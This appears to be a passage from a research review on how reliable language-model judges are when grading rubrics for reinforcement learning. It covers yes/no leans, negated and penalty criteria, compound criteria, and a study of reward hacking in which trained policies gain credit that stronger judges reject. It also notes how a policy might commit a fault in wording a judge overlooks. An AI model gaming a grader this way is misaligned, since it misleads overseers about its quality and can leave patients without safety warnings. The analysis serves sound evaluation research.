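No judge was fully consistent. Across three runs on identical prompts, GPT-5-mini's answers disagreed on only 0.8 percent of items, so most of its 5.7 percent inconsistency rate comes from the change of wording. Two of the small models were inconsistent more than half the time, which is worse than random answers would be. Larger models were generally more consistent, with odd exceptions. For example, Qwen 2.5 14B gave the same answer to both forms of the question on 71 percent of the toxicity items but on only 4 percent of the grammar items.

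What the lean scores mean depends on where zero lies. Hwang and colleagues describe the scores as mean-centered, which would make zero the average judge. But the formula in their appendix takes the share of yes answers across both forms and subtracts a half (it prints "5", evidently for 0.5), and the 14 scores average −1.3 instead of zero. So a score of zero means that the judge said yes exactly half the time, as any consistent judge must. A plus sign means too many yeses in absolute terms, and does not depend on what the other judges did. The formula also simplifies to

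$$\text{lean} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(p_{\text{yes,yes}} - p_{\text{no,no}}\right)$$

where the two terms are the shares of pairs with two yeses and with two noes. Combining this with the inconsistency rates, and weighting the tasks by size, GPT-5 gave two noes on about 3.7 percent of pairs and two yeses on about 1 percent. Llama 3.3 70B gave two yeses on 6.6 percent and two noes on 1.8 percent.

All four OpenAI judges leaned toward no and all four Llama judges toward yes, while the Qwen judges were split. With 3,300 pairs, the sampling error is roughly 0.2 points for the better judges, so most of these leans are probably real. But they are small, with none larger than four points except Qwen 2.5 3B's −18. A lean that raised every response's chance of a yes equally would also cancel out in GRPO.

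A judge with a lean near zero can still be unreliable. Llama 3.2 1B scores +0.19, yet it gave the same answer to both forms of the question on 92 percent of the grammar items, far more often than it would by guessing. It may have treated "incorrect" as "correct", answering yes twice for good sentences and no twice for bad ones. Or it may have leaned one way on grammar and the other way on the remaining tasks.

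Of the three most inconsistent judges here, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B barely lean toward either answer overall, and Qwen 2.5 3B defaults to "no". Krosnick's theory of satisficing would instead lead us to expect weak judges to make their extra mistakes toward yes.

The lean also depended on the task. After subtracting each judge's overall lean, Hwang and colleagues found that judges tended toward yes on grammar and toxicity and toward no on truthfulness and prohibited goals. This may be a bigger problem for rubrics than the overall leans. A medical rubric mixes criteria about facts, tone and safety, and if the same judge leans differently on each kind, the criteria will not affect the score in proportion to their weights.

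The written rationales show how a capable judge can contradict itself. One response sketched a video game that glorifies violence against civilians. When asked whether the response gave concrete guidance, GPT-5 said yes and cited the missions, weapons and graphics it described. GPT-5 also said yes when asked whether the response *avoided* concrete guidance, this time calling the description generic. Asking for a reason before the verdict did not prevent the contradiction. The response was arguably borderline, with some detail but no instructions, so either answer was easy to defend.

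### The printed position, the word and the verdict

Moral questions produce a larger effect. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found that most of the models they tested, unlike people, leaned toward "no" on moral dilemmas, so the models' advice depended on how the question was phrased. 404 Media reports that on everyday dilemmas from Reddit, switching between the two forms of a question changed people's answers by 4.6 percentage points and four models' answers by 9.8 to 33.7 points.

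A flipped pair can show that a model leans without showing what it leans toward. When a prompt ends "Answer ONLY with yes or no", "yes" is at once a particular word, the first option and an affirmative verdict. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separated the three in 1.35 million trials on ten frontier models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, with 23 combinations of model and reasoning setting. It used 20 moral dilemmas, nearly all with the same story texts that Cheung and colleagues had used. The models gave their own views rather than grading responses, so the effect sizes below may not carry over to judges applying a rubric.

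Each dilemma contrasts following a moral rule with breaking it for the greater good. Huang asked "Do you APPROVE" of breaking the rule and, separately, "Do you OPPOSE" it. Let p₊ be the probability that the model endorses breaking the rule when "yes" expresses the endorsement, and p₋ the probability when "no" expresses it. Two combinations of these numbers then separate the model's view from the effect of the form:

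$$z = p_+ + p_- - 1, \qquad b = p_+ - p_-$$

z measures how far a model endorses breaking the rule, and b measures its tendency to answer yes or no regardless of what the question asks. A model that always endorses breaking the rule has p₊ = p₋ = 1, so z is 1 and b is 0. A model that says yes to everything has p₊ = 1 and p₋ = 0, so z is 0 and b is +1. A model that says no to everything has a b of −1.

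The next step was to print the options in both orders, "yes or no" and "no or yes". Let d_yf be the value of b with "yes" first and d_nf the value with "no" first. The ordinary contrast, with "yes" first, splits exactly:

$$d_{\text{yf}} = \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{2}(d_{\text{yf}} - d_{\text{nf}})}_{\text{position}} + \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{2}(d_{\text{yf}} + d_{\text{nf}})}_{\text{word}}$$

A judge that favors whichever answer comes first will lean toward "yes" in one order and "no" in the other, so this bias appears in the difference between the two orders. A preference for the word "yes" or "no" itself stays the same in both orders, so it appears in their average.

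Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning turned off had the largest contrast, −0.91. This is the sum of a word term of −0.70, which favored "no", and a position term of −0.21, which favored the last option and so also favored "no" when "yes" was listed first. When "no" was listed first, the two terms opposed each other, and the contrast works out to −0.49. These figures are less certain than most in the study because only 43 percent of the planned sets of yes/no answers were complete.

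The word term still combines a preference for the word "yes" with a preference for the affirmative verdict. To separate them, Huang had the models answer with a letter, such as "A" for yes and "B" for no, and independently varied the verb, which letter meant yes, and the printed order. Averaging over the eight resulting combinations removes the effects of the model's view and of any preference for a letter or position, leaving a preference for the affirmative verdict.

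| Pull, from −1 to +1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning off | GPT-5.6-Luna, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary yes/no contrast | −0.91 | −0.08 |
| of which position | −0.21 | −0.05 |
| of which word | −0.70 | −0.03 |
| Affirmative verdict, with letters as answers | +0.04 | +0.42 |

GPT-5.6-Luna would pass an ordinary flipped-pair test, but when the answer options were letters, it often chose the affirmative answer both when asked whether it approved of an action and when asked whether it opposed it. This is closer to what survey researchers call acquiescence than Sonnet 4.5's behavior, which was mostly a preference for a particular word and position.

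Huang treats the verdict pull as a hidden part of Luna's yes/no answers, which no balancing of words and positions can expose. The numbers also allow another interpretation. In a yes/no question, the word term is the sum of the pull of the word and the pull of the verdict. Luna's sum is −0.03, so either a pull toward the word "no" cancels the verdict pull, or the verdict pull arises only when letters replace the words. If a judge has to reply "yes" or "no", only the sum matters, and Luna looks balanced. If the software asks for a letter or a number instead, the same judge might lean strongly toward the affirmative. Changing the output format could therefore change a judge's lean even if the rubric stays the same, though nobody seems to have tested this on graded responses.

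Huang repeated the test with other labels, including numerals and plus and minus signs, and at three levels of reasoning. Luna's verdict pull was clearly above zero in all fifteen cases, though more reasoning reduced it from +0.42 to +0.32 and then +0.22. But when Huang recast the whole question instead of swapping "approve" for "oppose", the pull fell to +0.13, which is not distinguishable from zero, and a pull of −0.29 toward the word "no" appeared. Sonnet 4.5's contrast barely changed in the same test, from −0.91 to −0.96. Luna's verdict pull therefore depends as much on how the pair of questions is worded as on the model.

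Leans were common across the rest of the panel, and 20 of the 23 configurations had at least one clear pull after correction for the number of comparisons. In the yes/no test, the Claude models' larger position pulls were toward the last option and the Gemini models' were toward the first, but the same model could lean the other way with different labels. Reasoning often helped when it took place. It moved Sonnet 4.5's contrast 0.70 closer to zero, and Claude Opus 5 at maximum effort had only small pulls of any kind. But a model may not reason even when asked to. At the low-effort setting, Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced no reasoning on 96.5 percent of calls.

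### Why a lean is worst on borderline cases

In Huang's data, the pulls were strongest on dilemmas where the model was nearly undecided, and disappeared where it had a firm view. Huang measured the firmness separately, by having each model rate both courses of action on number scales in 24 different formats. The difference between the ratings is θ, which runs from −1 to +1. A simple formula then describes the yes/no answers:

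$$p_{\pm} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\theta \pm m}{s}\right)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, m is the strength of the pull, and s is how gradually the answer changes as θ rises. If a rubric judge works the same way, θ stands for how clearly a response meets the criterion. In a hypothetical judge with an s of 0.2, a pull of 0.2 toward "no" would cut the chance of a yes from 50 to 27 percent for a borderline response, but only from 98 to 95 percent for a response with a θ of 0.8.

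So a constant pull inside the judge produces an uneven error in its verdicts, which GRPO does not cancel. With this judge, moving from a θ of −0.8 to borderline would raise the chance of credit by 26 points, and moving from borderline to 0.8 would raise it by 68. Without a lean, each step would raise it by 48 points. The lean would therefore reduce the reward for a first attempt at a criterion and increase the reward for perfecting one the policy already half meets. A lean toward yes would have the opposite effect.

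This also explains why a lean measured on one set of items may not predict the lean on another. A judge tested only on clear cases will seem balanced. Huang fitted the formula to Claude Haiku 4.5 on the original dilemmas and used it to predict the average pulls on ten new ones before looking at the answers. The predictions were close. The predicted pull of the word was −0.44 and the observed pull was −0.49, while for the position the figures were −0.37 and −0.32. However, predictions for individual dilemmas were weak, and for the position, reusing the old average would have done better.

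Huang's last method removes the yes/no answer. The model writes what it would do in its own words, and another model records which course it chose. Two models from different families did the recording, and according to both, 97.5 percent of the 23,035 answers committed to a course. The two agreed on 99.3 percent of the answers they both scored and never recorded opposite choices. The recorded choices also tracked the number-scale ratings closely, with a median correlation of 0.87.

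A rubric judge could similarly write down what a response says about the dose, for example, and leave a second model to turn that description into a verdict. This would take two calls per criterion. Huang's results give some reason to expect the second step to be reliable when the description is definite. They provide little evidence about whether the description would be right, because moral dilemmas have no answer key. Deciding whether "between 100 and 200" is close enough to "about 150" would also still be a borderline call.

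### Training as a possible cause

One guess was that a judge might lean toward yes because developers train chat models to be agreeable. According to 404 Media, Cheung and colleagues think companies may have introduced or amplified a lean toward "no" in the same stage of training, when they tried to align models with their own idea of good behavior.

Parikh's study tests agreeableness more directly. It covers 106 models and 20 everyday choices, such as what to name a cat. The neutral version of a question is "Is Willow the better choice?" and the leading version is "Willow is the better choice, right?" Parikh asked about both options each time so that a model's preference between them would cancel out. In five of six model families, the oldest releases agreed about as much or more with the leading version, and the newest agreed less. GPT-3.5 Turbo agreed 4 points more and GPT-6.1-Sol 28 points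 less. When letters replaced "yes" and "no", much of the older models' extra agreement shrank toward zero, so part of it was a tendency to answer "yes". The newer models still agreed less with the leading version.

Newer models can still be swayed. Ending the sentence with "maybe?" instead of "right?" raised agreement by 27 points on average, and did so in 103 of the 106 models. Parikh also tested four openly documented models at different stages of training. All four showed this gap only after the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. That supports the idea that assistant training creates such effects, although a judge applying a rubric criterion usually has no user whose mood it could respond to.

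The neutral questions are closer to what a judge sees, and small changes in their wording shifted how often models said yes. A model with a clear preference would say yes to "Is Willow the better choice?" for one option and no for the other, averaging 50 percent. Models averaged 48 percent when the prompt named only the option in question, but 31 percent when it named both, because they often said no to each. They said yes to "Should I go with Willow?" 71 percent of the time, which is less surprising because both names could be good enough. The same models could look slightly, strongly or not at all inclined toward "no", depending on which question a researcher chose.

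### Acquiescence and leniency

An acquiescent judge tends to say "yes" or agree with whatever the question claims, while a lenient judge tends to give the verdict that favors the response. If a response never gives a starting dose, both would wrongly answer yes to "The response names a correct starting dose". Reversing the criterion to "The response fails to name a correct starting dose" separates them, because the acquiescent judge would still answer yes and the lenient judge would answer no.

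| Judge | "Names a correct starting dose" | "Fails to name a correct starting dose" |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | no | yes |
| Acquiescent | yes | yes |
| Lenient | yes | no |

Data from Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, show both patterns on questions with known answers. The researchers gave 29 models short inferences about probability and turned off step-by-step reasoning where they could. For example, if Savir might be at a party, it does not follow that he probably will be. The questions used wordings such as "Is it true that" and "Is it false that" the conclusion holds. Fifteen models leaned toward yes and fourteen toward no. On a scale from −1 (always no) to +1 (always yes), Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored +0.10, Claude Opus 4.7 −0.25 and GPT-5.4-mini −0.34, and some of the smallest models scored beyond ±0.6.

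Accepting an invalid inference corresponds to giving false credit. A model does this by answering yes to the affirmative form of the question or no to the negated form. The rates below are 100 percent minus Hasan and colleagues' accuracy figures, so they also count a few unclear answers as errors.

| Model | Invalid inferences accepted, affirmative form | Invalid inferences accepted, negated form |
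|---|---|---|
| Aya Expanse 32B | 69% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 65% | 6% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 1% | 98% |

Aya and DeepSeek look equally lenient in the affirmative form alone. The negated form shows that DeepSeek mostly said yes whatever the question, including to about nine in ten questions asking whether a *valid* inference was false. Aya still accepted 56 percent of the bad inferences when accepting them required a "no", as a lenient judge would. But it also rejected 48 percent of the valid inferences in the negated form, so much of that 56 percent may be guessing rather than leniency. Gemma nearly always says no, so it looks almost perfect in the affirmative form and almost useless in the negated one. A developer who tested it only with affirmative questions about bad inferences would wrongly conclude that it was a strict judge.

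A rubric normally states each criterion in one form, which fills only one column of such a table. Comparing the verdicts with physicians' labels, as HealthBench does, can reveal how often a judge gives false credit on that form, but not whether the judge is biased toward saying "yes" or toward giving credit. Fan and Yoon's deletion test has the same limitation, because nobody asked GPT-4o-mini whether the responses it still credited *lacked* the deleted content. Reversing the criterion would remove the false credit only if the model would have said yes to that question too.

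## Negated criteria and penalty criteria

A rubric can discourage a fault by rewarding its absence or by penalizing its presence. Suppose a patient on the blood thinner warfarin asks a chatbot what to take for back pain. Ibuprofen is a poor choice because taking it with warfarin raises the risk of bleeding. The rubric could include a negated requirement, which awards points if the response avoids recommending ibuprofen, or a penalty criterion, which deducts points if the response recommends it. An omission criterion is a penalty criterion for something the response leaves out. The table shows the correct verdicts and points for three responses, with the plain requirement for comparison.

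| Form | Criterion | Recommends ibuprofen | Never mentions it | Advises against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requirement, +5 | "Advises against ibuprofen" | no, 0 | no, 0 | yes, +5 |
| Negated requirement, +5 | "Avoids recommending ibuprofen" | no, 0 | yes, +5 | yes, +5 |
| Penalty criterion, −5 | "Recommends ibuprofen" | yes, −5 | no, 0 | no, 0 |
| Omission criterion, −5 | "Fails to advise against ibuprofen" | yes, −5 | yes, −5 | no, 0 |

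The negated requirement always gives 5 points more than the penalty criterion, so with an accurate judge GRPO would treat the two alike. The same is true of the plain requirement and the omission criterion. But "avoids recommending" and "fails to advise against" set different standards, although both sound negative. A response that never mentions ibuprofen gets a yes on both, which counts in its favor on the first and against it on the second.

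### When "criteria met: true" means a bad response

Many judge prompts are based on HealthBench's, in which the judge returns a true-or-false field called "criteria_met". On a penalty criterion, true means that the response has the fault. A judge that took true to mean that the response is good would return true for good responses, which would lose points, and false for bad ones, which would avoid the penalty. If the judge always made this mistake, the factor (1 − a − b) from the error model would be −1, and training would encourage the fault.

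HealthBench's prompt includes an example to prevent this. A user asks whether smoking is good for you, the assistant says no, and the criterion is "fails to give the user accurate information". The correct value is false because the response was accurate. *RubricHub* (2026) and *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) include nearly the same note in their judge prompts.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) use a longer version in *LEXRUBRIC*, a benchmark of 649 Chinese legal questions with 12,337 criteria worth between −10 and 10 points. Their prompt adds a separate explanation of negative criteria, and the last line about each criterion states whether it is negative. The explanation addresses penalty criteria that mention something a good response would do. For example, one criterion worth −8 applies if the answer treats a dispute as a private loan "without questioning that characterization".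 A judge might notice that the response did question it and return true because the words match. The researchers therefore instruct the judge to look only for the fault.

Under the same prompt, the judge must return false if a match is too general or takes several steps of inference. A doubtful match therefore earns no credit on a positive criterion and no penalty on a penalty criterion, which makes the judge strict about merits but lenient about faults. The judge, Qwen3.6-27B, agreed with legal experts on 79.4 percent of items, but that figure combines positive and negative criteria, so it doesn't show whether the explanation works.

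In *Autorubric*, an open-source grading library (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), MET means that the response contains what the criterion describes and UNMET means that it doesn't, for both positive and negative criteria. The prompt labels each criterion as positive or negative and adds that a response gets UNMET if it mentions the problematic thing "only to warn against it". This matters in the warfarin example, because a response can hardly advise against ibuprofen without naming it. The definition suits omissions less well, because the judge has to answer MET when something is missing from the response.

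Autorubric also limits the final score to between 0 and 1. Suppose a rubric has one positive criterion worth 5 points and two penalties of 5 points each. A response that meets the positive criterion scores 0 whether it incurs one penalty or both. If developers used this score as a reward, a policy that incurred both penalties would gain nothing by avoiding only one. HealthBench preserves the difference by letting individual responses score below zero.

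Yazdani and colleagues use a separate prompt for pitfalls, which they define as mistakes or omissions that a good response should avoid. They instruct the judge to answer PRESENT if the response commits the pitfall, and specify that leaving out something the pitfall requires counts. Software then converts PRESENT to 0 and NOT_PRESENT to 1, so a 1 always counts in the response's favor. The judge never sees the point values.

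This prompt may also work better for criteria whose wording conflicts with their sign. For example, one science pitfall from Gunjal and colleagues, taken literally, penalizes a correct answer. Asked whether a correct answer commits the pitfall, the judge would probably say no, but it has to guess which fault the criterion's writer meant.

Even rubrics written by experts contain such conflicts. *JHealthBench-L* (2026) reports that physicians adapting HealthBench for Japan found criteria with inverted polarity. In one case they kept the affirmative text and changed the points to +8. They also deleted negated duplicates of positive criteria, including a −5 criterion that read "fails to state not to feed or hydrate the neighbor". With an accurate judge, such a pair counts the same advice twice. But if both criteria are worth 5 points and the judge reverses the negative one, a response that gives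 the advice gains 5 and loses 5, while one that omits it gets 0 on each. Both total 0, so the model has no incentive to give the advice.

### Reversing the criterion or the response

Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether a judge changes its verdict when the meaning of a criterion changes. They took 1,000 HealthBench conversations with responses from two small models, Gemma and LLaMA, and had Mistral-7B rewrite a criterion for each to mean the opposite. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then applied both versions to the same response. In a second test, the criterion stayed the same and Mistral-7B wrote one response to satisfy it and another to violate it, which gave 493 usable pairs.

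| What changed | Expected flip | Flip in the wrong direction | Yes both times | No both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion (Gemma responses) | 16.8% | – | 0.8% | 82.4% |
| Criterion (LLaMA responses) | 32.2% | – | 3.1% | 64.7% |
| Response | 37.7% | 17.8% | 21.7% | 22.7% |

Bagaria and colleagues conclude that the judge often fails to track either kind of change. The results for reversed criteria look very poor, but in nearly all the failures the judge answered "no" to both the original criterion and its reversal, which can be correct. If "names the correct starting dose" becomes "names an incorrect starting dose", a response that gives no dose meets neither criterion. The researchers checked by hand that the rewritten criteria reversed the meaning, but a pair like this could easily pass that check.

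There is another reason to suspect the criteria and not just the judge. Hwang and colleagues found that Qwen 2.5 7B gave the same answer to both forms on only 16.7 percent of their flipped pairs, compared with 83 and 68 percent here. Their questions used clearer opposites, such as toxic and non-toxic. But medical criteria are also harder to judge, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the rewriting.

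Mistral-7B was a risky choice of writer for this job, because open-weight models often answer questions with negation wrongly. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied the internals of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They found that the models contain components that process negation correctly, but attention in the late layers promotes simple shortcuts instead. Accuracy rose greatly when the researchers disabled that attention.

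The test with reversed responses is more informative, because the correct verdicts are known if Mistral-7B followed its instructions. Overall, the judge returned yes for 59 percent of the responses meant to satisfy the criterion and 40 percent of those meant to violate it. That makes (1 − a − b) about 0.20, so a policy trained on these verdicts would get about a fifth of the intended incentive. Verdicts flipped in the right direction about twice as often as in the wrong one. The true figure for the incentive could be higher, since some responses may not have satisfied or violated the criterion as instructed.

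Bagaria and colleagues also trained text classifiers to predict the judge's verdict from the criterion alone. On held-out criteria, the classifiers' balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on yeses and on noes) was 80 to 88 percent, where guessing would give 50. Words such as "fail" and "not" were more common in criteria that got a no.

An accurate judge could produce both patterns. Some criteria are harder to meet, and a classifier can learn that few responses give a precise dose while many advise seeing a doctor. And if a criterion begins "Fails to", a decent response should get a no. Yazdani and colleagues found that verdicts from GPT-5.5, a much stronger judge, were similarly predictable. Their network saw only the prompt and the criterion, and across four datasets it ranked a random yes above a random no about 74 percent of the time. They interpret this as variation in difficulty.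 Bagaria and colleagues acknowledge that difficulty could explain their classifiers' success, and they ran the reversals to rule it out. The case that wording influences the verdict therefore depends mostly on those reversals.

### Negation in current judges

Han and Kim (2026) provide the best evidence on recent judges in *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*. They wrote 12 criteria for emotional-support conversations in an affirmative and a negated form with the same meaning, so a consistent judge should give the same verdict on both. They also paired a conditional form ("if the client has not asked for advice...") with one that stated an exception. Six inexpensive models judged 60 real dialogues and 144 constructed cases, using criteria in English and in Korean, with reasoning off or at its lowest setting. Verdicts on the affirmative and negated forms differed in 12.1 percent of cases in English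 and 14.1 percent in Korean.

How often the models changed their verdicts on the constructed cases varied widely. Counting both kinds of pair, the rate in English ranged from 2.8 percent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to 10.1 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5. In Korean it ranged from 3.8 percent for Claude Sonnet 5.5 to 24.3 percent for GPT-5.4 nano. A larger model, Claude Opus 5.5, changed its verdict between affirmative and negated criteria in none of the English cases and 3.5 percent of the Korean ones. It was also allowed to reason, so its consistency may not be due to its size. Some of the changes are random, since GPT-5.4 nano in particular often gave different verdicts on identical requests.

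One error resembles the confusion over penalty criteria. The Korean criterion was that the counselor "does not finish the final turn without summarizing", and the counselor's last turn did summarize the conversation. Claude Haiku 4.5 returned "violated", explaining that the counselor *did* summarize. It read the conversation correctly but applied the criterion backwards. Negating a requirement to include something produces a double negative like this one. A criterion with a single negation, such as "Avoids recommending ibuprofen", is simpler, and judges may handle it better.

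Han and Kim measured consistency without human labels, so when a verdict changed, they could tell that at least one of the two verdicts was wrong but not which one. Claude drafted all the criteria and constructed cases, which may have helped the Claude judges. Showing the judges examples of satisfying and violating behavior raised agreement between models on negated criteria from 0.78 to 0.85 in English and from 0.51 to 0.56 in Korean, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

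*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) presents RuVerBench, which tests judges against human labels on research reports and coding sessions. The best judges had a balanced accuracy of 94.7 percent on the reports (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and 89.4 percent on the coding sessions (GPT-5.4). Since (1 − a − b) is twice the balanced accuracy minus 1, its average values for these judges are about 0.89 and 0.79. The scores do not separate positive from negative criteria, but the paper's opening example, condensed from a real case, is a false yes on a negated criterion, which required an assistant to avoid quoting its hidden instructions. The assistant refused to reveal a password-like key but cited a hidden rule as its reason, and the judge passed it because it had refused.

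Recent models still struggle with negation in tasks other than judging. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" When a model had answered the plain question correctly, it often gave the same answer to the negated one. Claude Sonnet 5 did so 40 percent of the time and GPT-5.6 Luna 52 percent. Models repeated their original answers more often when they were more confident in them. These rates probably overstate the problem for rubrics, because the questions are odd and have countless right answers, while a judge only has to recognize whether a stated condition holds.

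The form of the negation also matters. Hasan and colleagues report very different accuracy on the same content depending on whether the negation used a prefix or the word "not". A judge might therefore treat "gives unsafe advice" and "gives advice that is not safe" differently, although their test used logical inferences rather than graded responses.

### The same lean under two polarities

Nobody seems to have trained two policies on rubrics that differ only in polarity, so what follows is an inference from the error model. Let w be the points at stake, with a and b again the chances of a wrong yes and a wrong no. Assume that both rates stay the same when the author switches from "avoids recommending ibuprofen" to a penalty for "recommends ibuprofen". A clean response, meaning one without the fault, then beats a faulty one by the same expected margin in either form:

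$$\underbrace{w(1-b) - wa}_{\text{negated requirement}} \;=\; \underbrace{-wa + w(1-b)}_{\text{penalty criterion}} \;=\; w(1-a-b)$$

*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) describes a judge that accepted 10.4 percent of absent elements and rejected 0.1 percent of present ones. With those rates and 5 points at stake, the expected points are:

| Form | Clean response | Faulty response | Difference |
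|---|---|---|---|
| "Avoids recommending ibuprofen", +5 | 5.0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| "Recommends ibuprofen", −5 | −0.5 | −5.0 | 4.5 |

The average incentive is the same, but the grader's errors affect different responses. About one faulty response in ten keeps its credit under the negated requirement, while about one clean response in ten loses points under the penalty.

This affects how noisy training becomes as the policy improves. Once none of the 16 responses in a group has the fault, the penalty criterion wrongly marks down at least one of them in 83 percent of groups, compared with 2 percent for the negated requirement. If the responses tie on everything else, dividing by the standard deviation magnifies these false differences. Early in training, when most responses have the fault, the negated requirement is the noisier form.

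Random errors of this kind mostly average out. Errors that correlate with some feature of the response don't, and they should teach the policy different habits under the two forms. With the negated requirement, the policy gains by exploiting the judge's blind spots, committing the fault in ways the judge overlooks, such as recommending "an over-the-counter anti-inflammatory" without naming ibuprofen. The penalty instead leads to over-avoidance, because the policy gains by leaving out whatever draws a false yes. If the judge sometimes penalizes responses that name ibuprofen only to warn against it, the safest response never mentions ibuprofen, and a patient who has some at home gets no warning.

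A judge that leans toward no reverses the two risks. It denies credit to clean responses under the negated requirement and lets faulty ones escape the penalty. A lenient judge, which favors the response whatever the wording, lets the fault through in both forms:

| Judge's tendency | Negated requirement | Penalty criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Too many yeses | faulty responses keep credit | clean responses lose points |
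| Too many noes | clean responses lose credit | faulty responses escape |
| Lenient | faulty responses keep credit | faulty responses escape |

Therefore, if the judge accepted 10.4 percent of absent elements because it is lenient, rather than because it tends to say yes, the false penalties calculated above would not occur.

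## Criteria that ask two things at once

Suppose the patient on warfarin asks about acetaminophen. It is a safer painkiller than ibuprofen, but regular use can still strengthen warfarin's effect. The rubric awards 4 points if the response "states the dose and warns of the interaction". A response that gives the dose but no warning meets half of the criterion, and the judge can only answer yes or no.

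HealthBench's judge prompt, which *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) reprints, instructs the judge to return true for a criterion with several requirements only if the response meets all of them. The judge prompt in *NPCBench* (2026), a benchmark on nasopharyngeal cancer, likewise requires the judge to return false when a response only partly satisfies a positive criterion.

Both prompts make an exception for lists that begin with "such as", "for example" or "including". In HealthBench's example, a criterion calls for side effects such as nausea, vomiting and constipation, and a response that mentions only cramps still passes. That is the natural reading of "such as", but "including" is riskier. An author who writes "lists warning signs of bleeding, including black stools" may well consider black stools essential, yet a response that mentions only nosebleeds would pass. To require black stools under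 these prompts, the author has to write "and", which creates a compound criterion.

### Wrong credit that grows during training

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how a judge applies the all-parts rule while a policy trains against it. The Scale AI team used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately on 12,519 medical prompts and 19,806 science prompts, with rubrics from the RubricHub collection. They trained twice in each domain, changing only the judge, with GPT-4o-mini as the weak judge and GPT-OSS-120B as the strong one.

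The reference judge was a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, three models from different companies. The panel had no influence on training. It applied the same rubrics to the same responses with the same prompt, which contained the all-parts rule, so any difference in verdicts came from the judges.

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues had the policy answer 300 test prompts and looked at the criteria for which it had just begun to receive credit. They then asked what share of that new credit the panel rejected. Let n be 1 if the training judge credits criterion k on prompt i now but did not 25 steps earlier, and let u be 1 if all three panel members reject it. With w as the criterion's weight,

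$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum_{i,k} w_{ik}\, n_{ik}\, u_{ik}}{\sum_{i,k} w_{ik}\, n_{ik}}$$

Under the weak judge, the rate rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15 and 21 percent in medicine and between 19 and 28 percent in science, with no upward trend. Larger medical policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, also started near 39 percent under GPT-4o-mini and rose by about 25 points.

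The starting levels are high partly because the rate counts only new credit. A judge that wavers on a criterion will credit it at one checkpoint and not at another, so doubtful verdicts are overrepresented among new ones. The rate could also rise because the policy had stopped improving, since genuine new credit would run out while the wavering continued. But that was not all that was happening, because in the medical run the weak judge's reward kept rising until about the end of training, while the panel's reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and had slipped to 0.36 by step 450.

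HealthBench scores showed the same pattern as the panel's. Under the weak judge, the medical policy rose from 0.214 to a peak of 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277. Mahmoud and colleagues describe this as losing 25 percent of the gain, but their printed scores work out to 19 percent. Under the strong judge, the policy reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316. They trained each combination only once, so a second run might look somewhat different. However, the same pattern appeared in both domains and at three policy sizes, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

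They also found a warning sign that doesn't require a second judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, had it write responses, and measured how much less probable those responses were when the rubric was removed. This gap narrowed as the policy learned to cover the rubric without seeing it. Under the weak judge, the gap stopped narrowing midway through training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's reward, while the training reward gave no such signal.

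### What the judges wrongly credited

The four runs produced 53,447 wrong credits. For each one, GPT-5.4 read the training judge's and the panel's explanations, then wrote a sentence on what the training judge had failed to enforce. A smaller model sorted these sentences.

| Type of wrong credit | Share | What the judge did |
|---|---|---|
| Partly met compound criterion | 36.0% | accepted one of two requirements, or too few items from a required list |
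| Implicit content treated as explicit | 34.6% | inferred a claim the response never made, or overlooked a missing reason or qualifier |
| Imprecise matching | 29.4% | accepted a related concept, or a response on the right general topic |

In nearly all of the first group, 32.9 percentage points, the criterion required two things and the response supplied one. The true share may be larger, because the second group includes responses that made a recommendation but left out the required explanation, and "recommends X and explains why" is also a compound criterion. Counting all the cases with a missing reason or qualifier (16.6 percent) would bring the total to 52.6 percent.

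However, these shares do not show that compound criteria are more error-prone than simple ones, because Mahmoud and colleagues do not report how many criteria were compound. If half were, a 36 percent share of the errors would be lower than expected. The instruction to name a requirement that the judge "failed to enforce" may also have encouraged GPT-5.4 to describe errors as missed parts. Estimates for other rubrics vary widely. In *Are We Grading Properly?*, Dixit and Hosseini (2026) had five models look for compound criteria in HealthBench Professional, a set of 1,135 criteria written by physicians. GPT-5.4 flagged 29.6 percent, but a majority of the five models agreed on only 11.3 percent.

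The mix of errors hardly changed during training and was nearly the same for both judges, although the weak judge made about seven times as many errors. The policy gained more wrong credit of every kind, so it does not seem to have learned to exploit compound criteria in particular.

A stricter judge would solve only part of the problem. When the panel members used the rubric to compare the strong-judge medical policy with the untrained model, they preferred the trained policy on 85.8 percent of prompts. Without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4 percent. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. Responses nearly tripled in length. The no-rubric prompt somewhat favors the shorter response, since it makes conciseness one of five dimensions and warns against rewarding long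 lists that contain errors, but this preference can't easily explain the drop in factual correctness.

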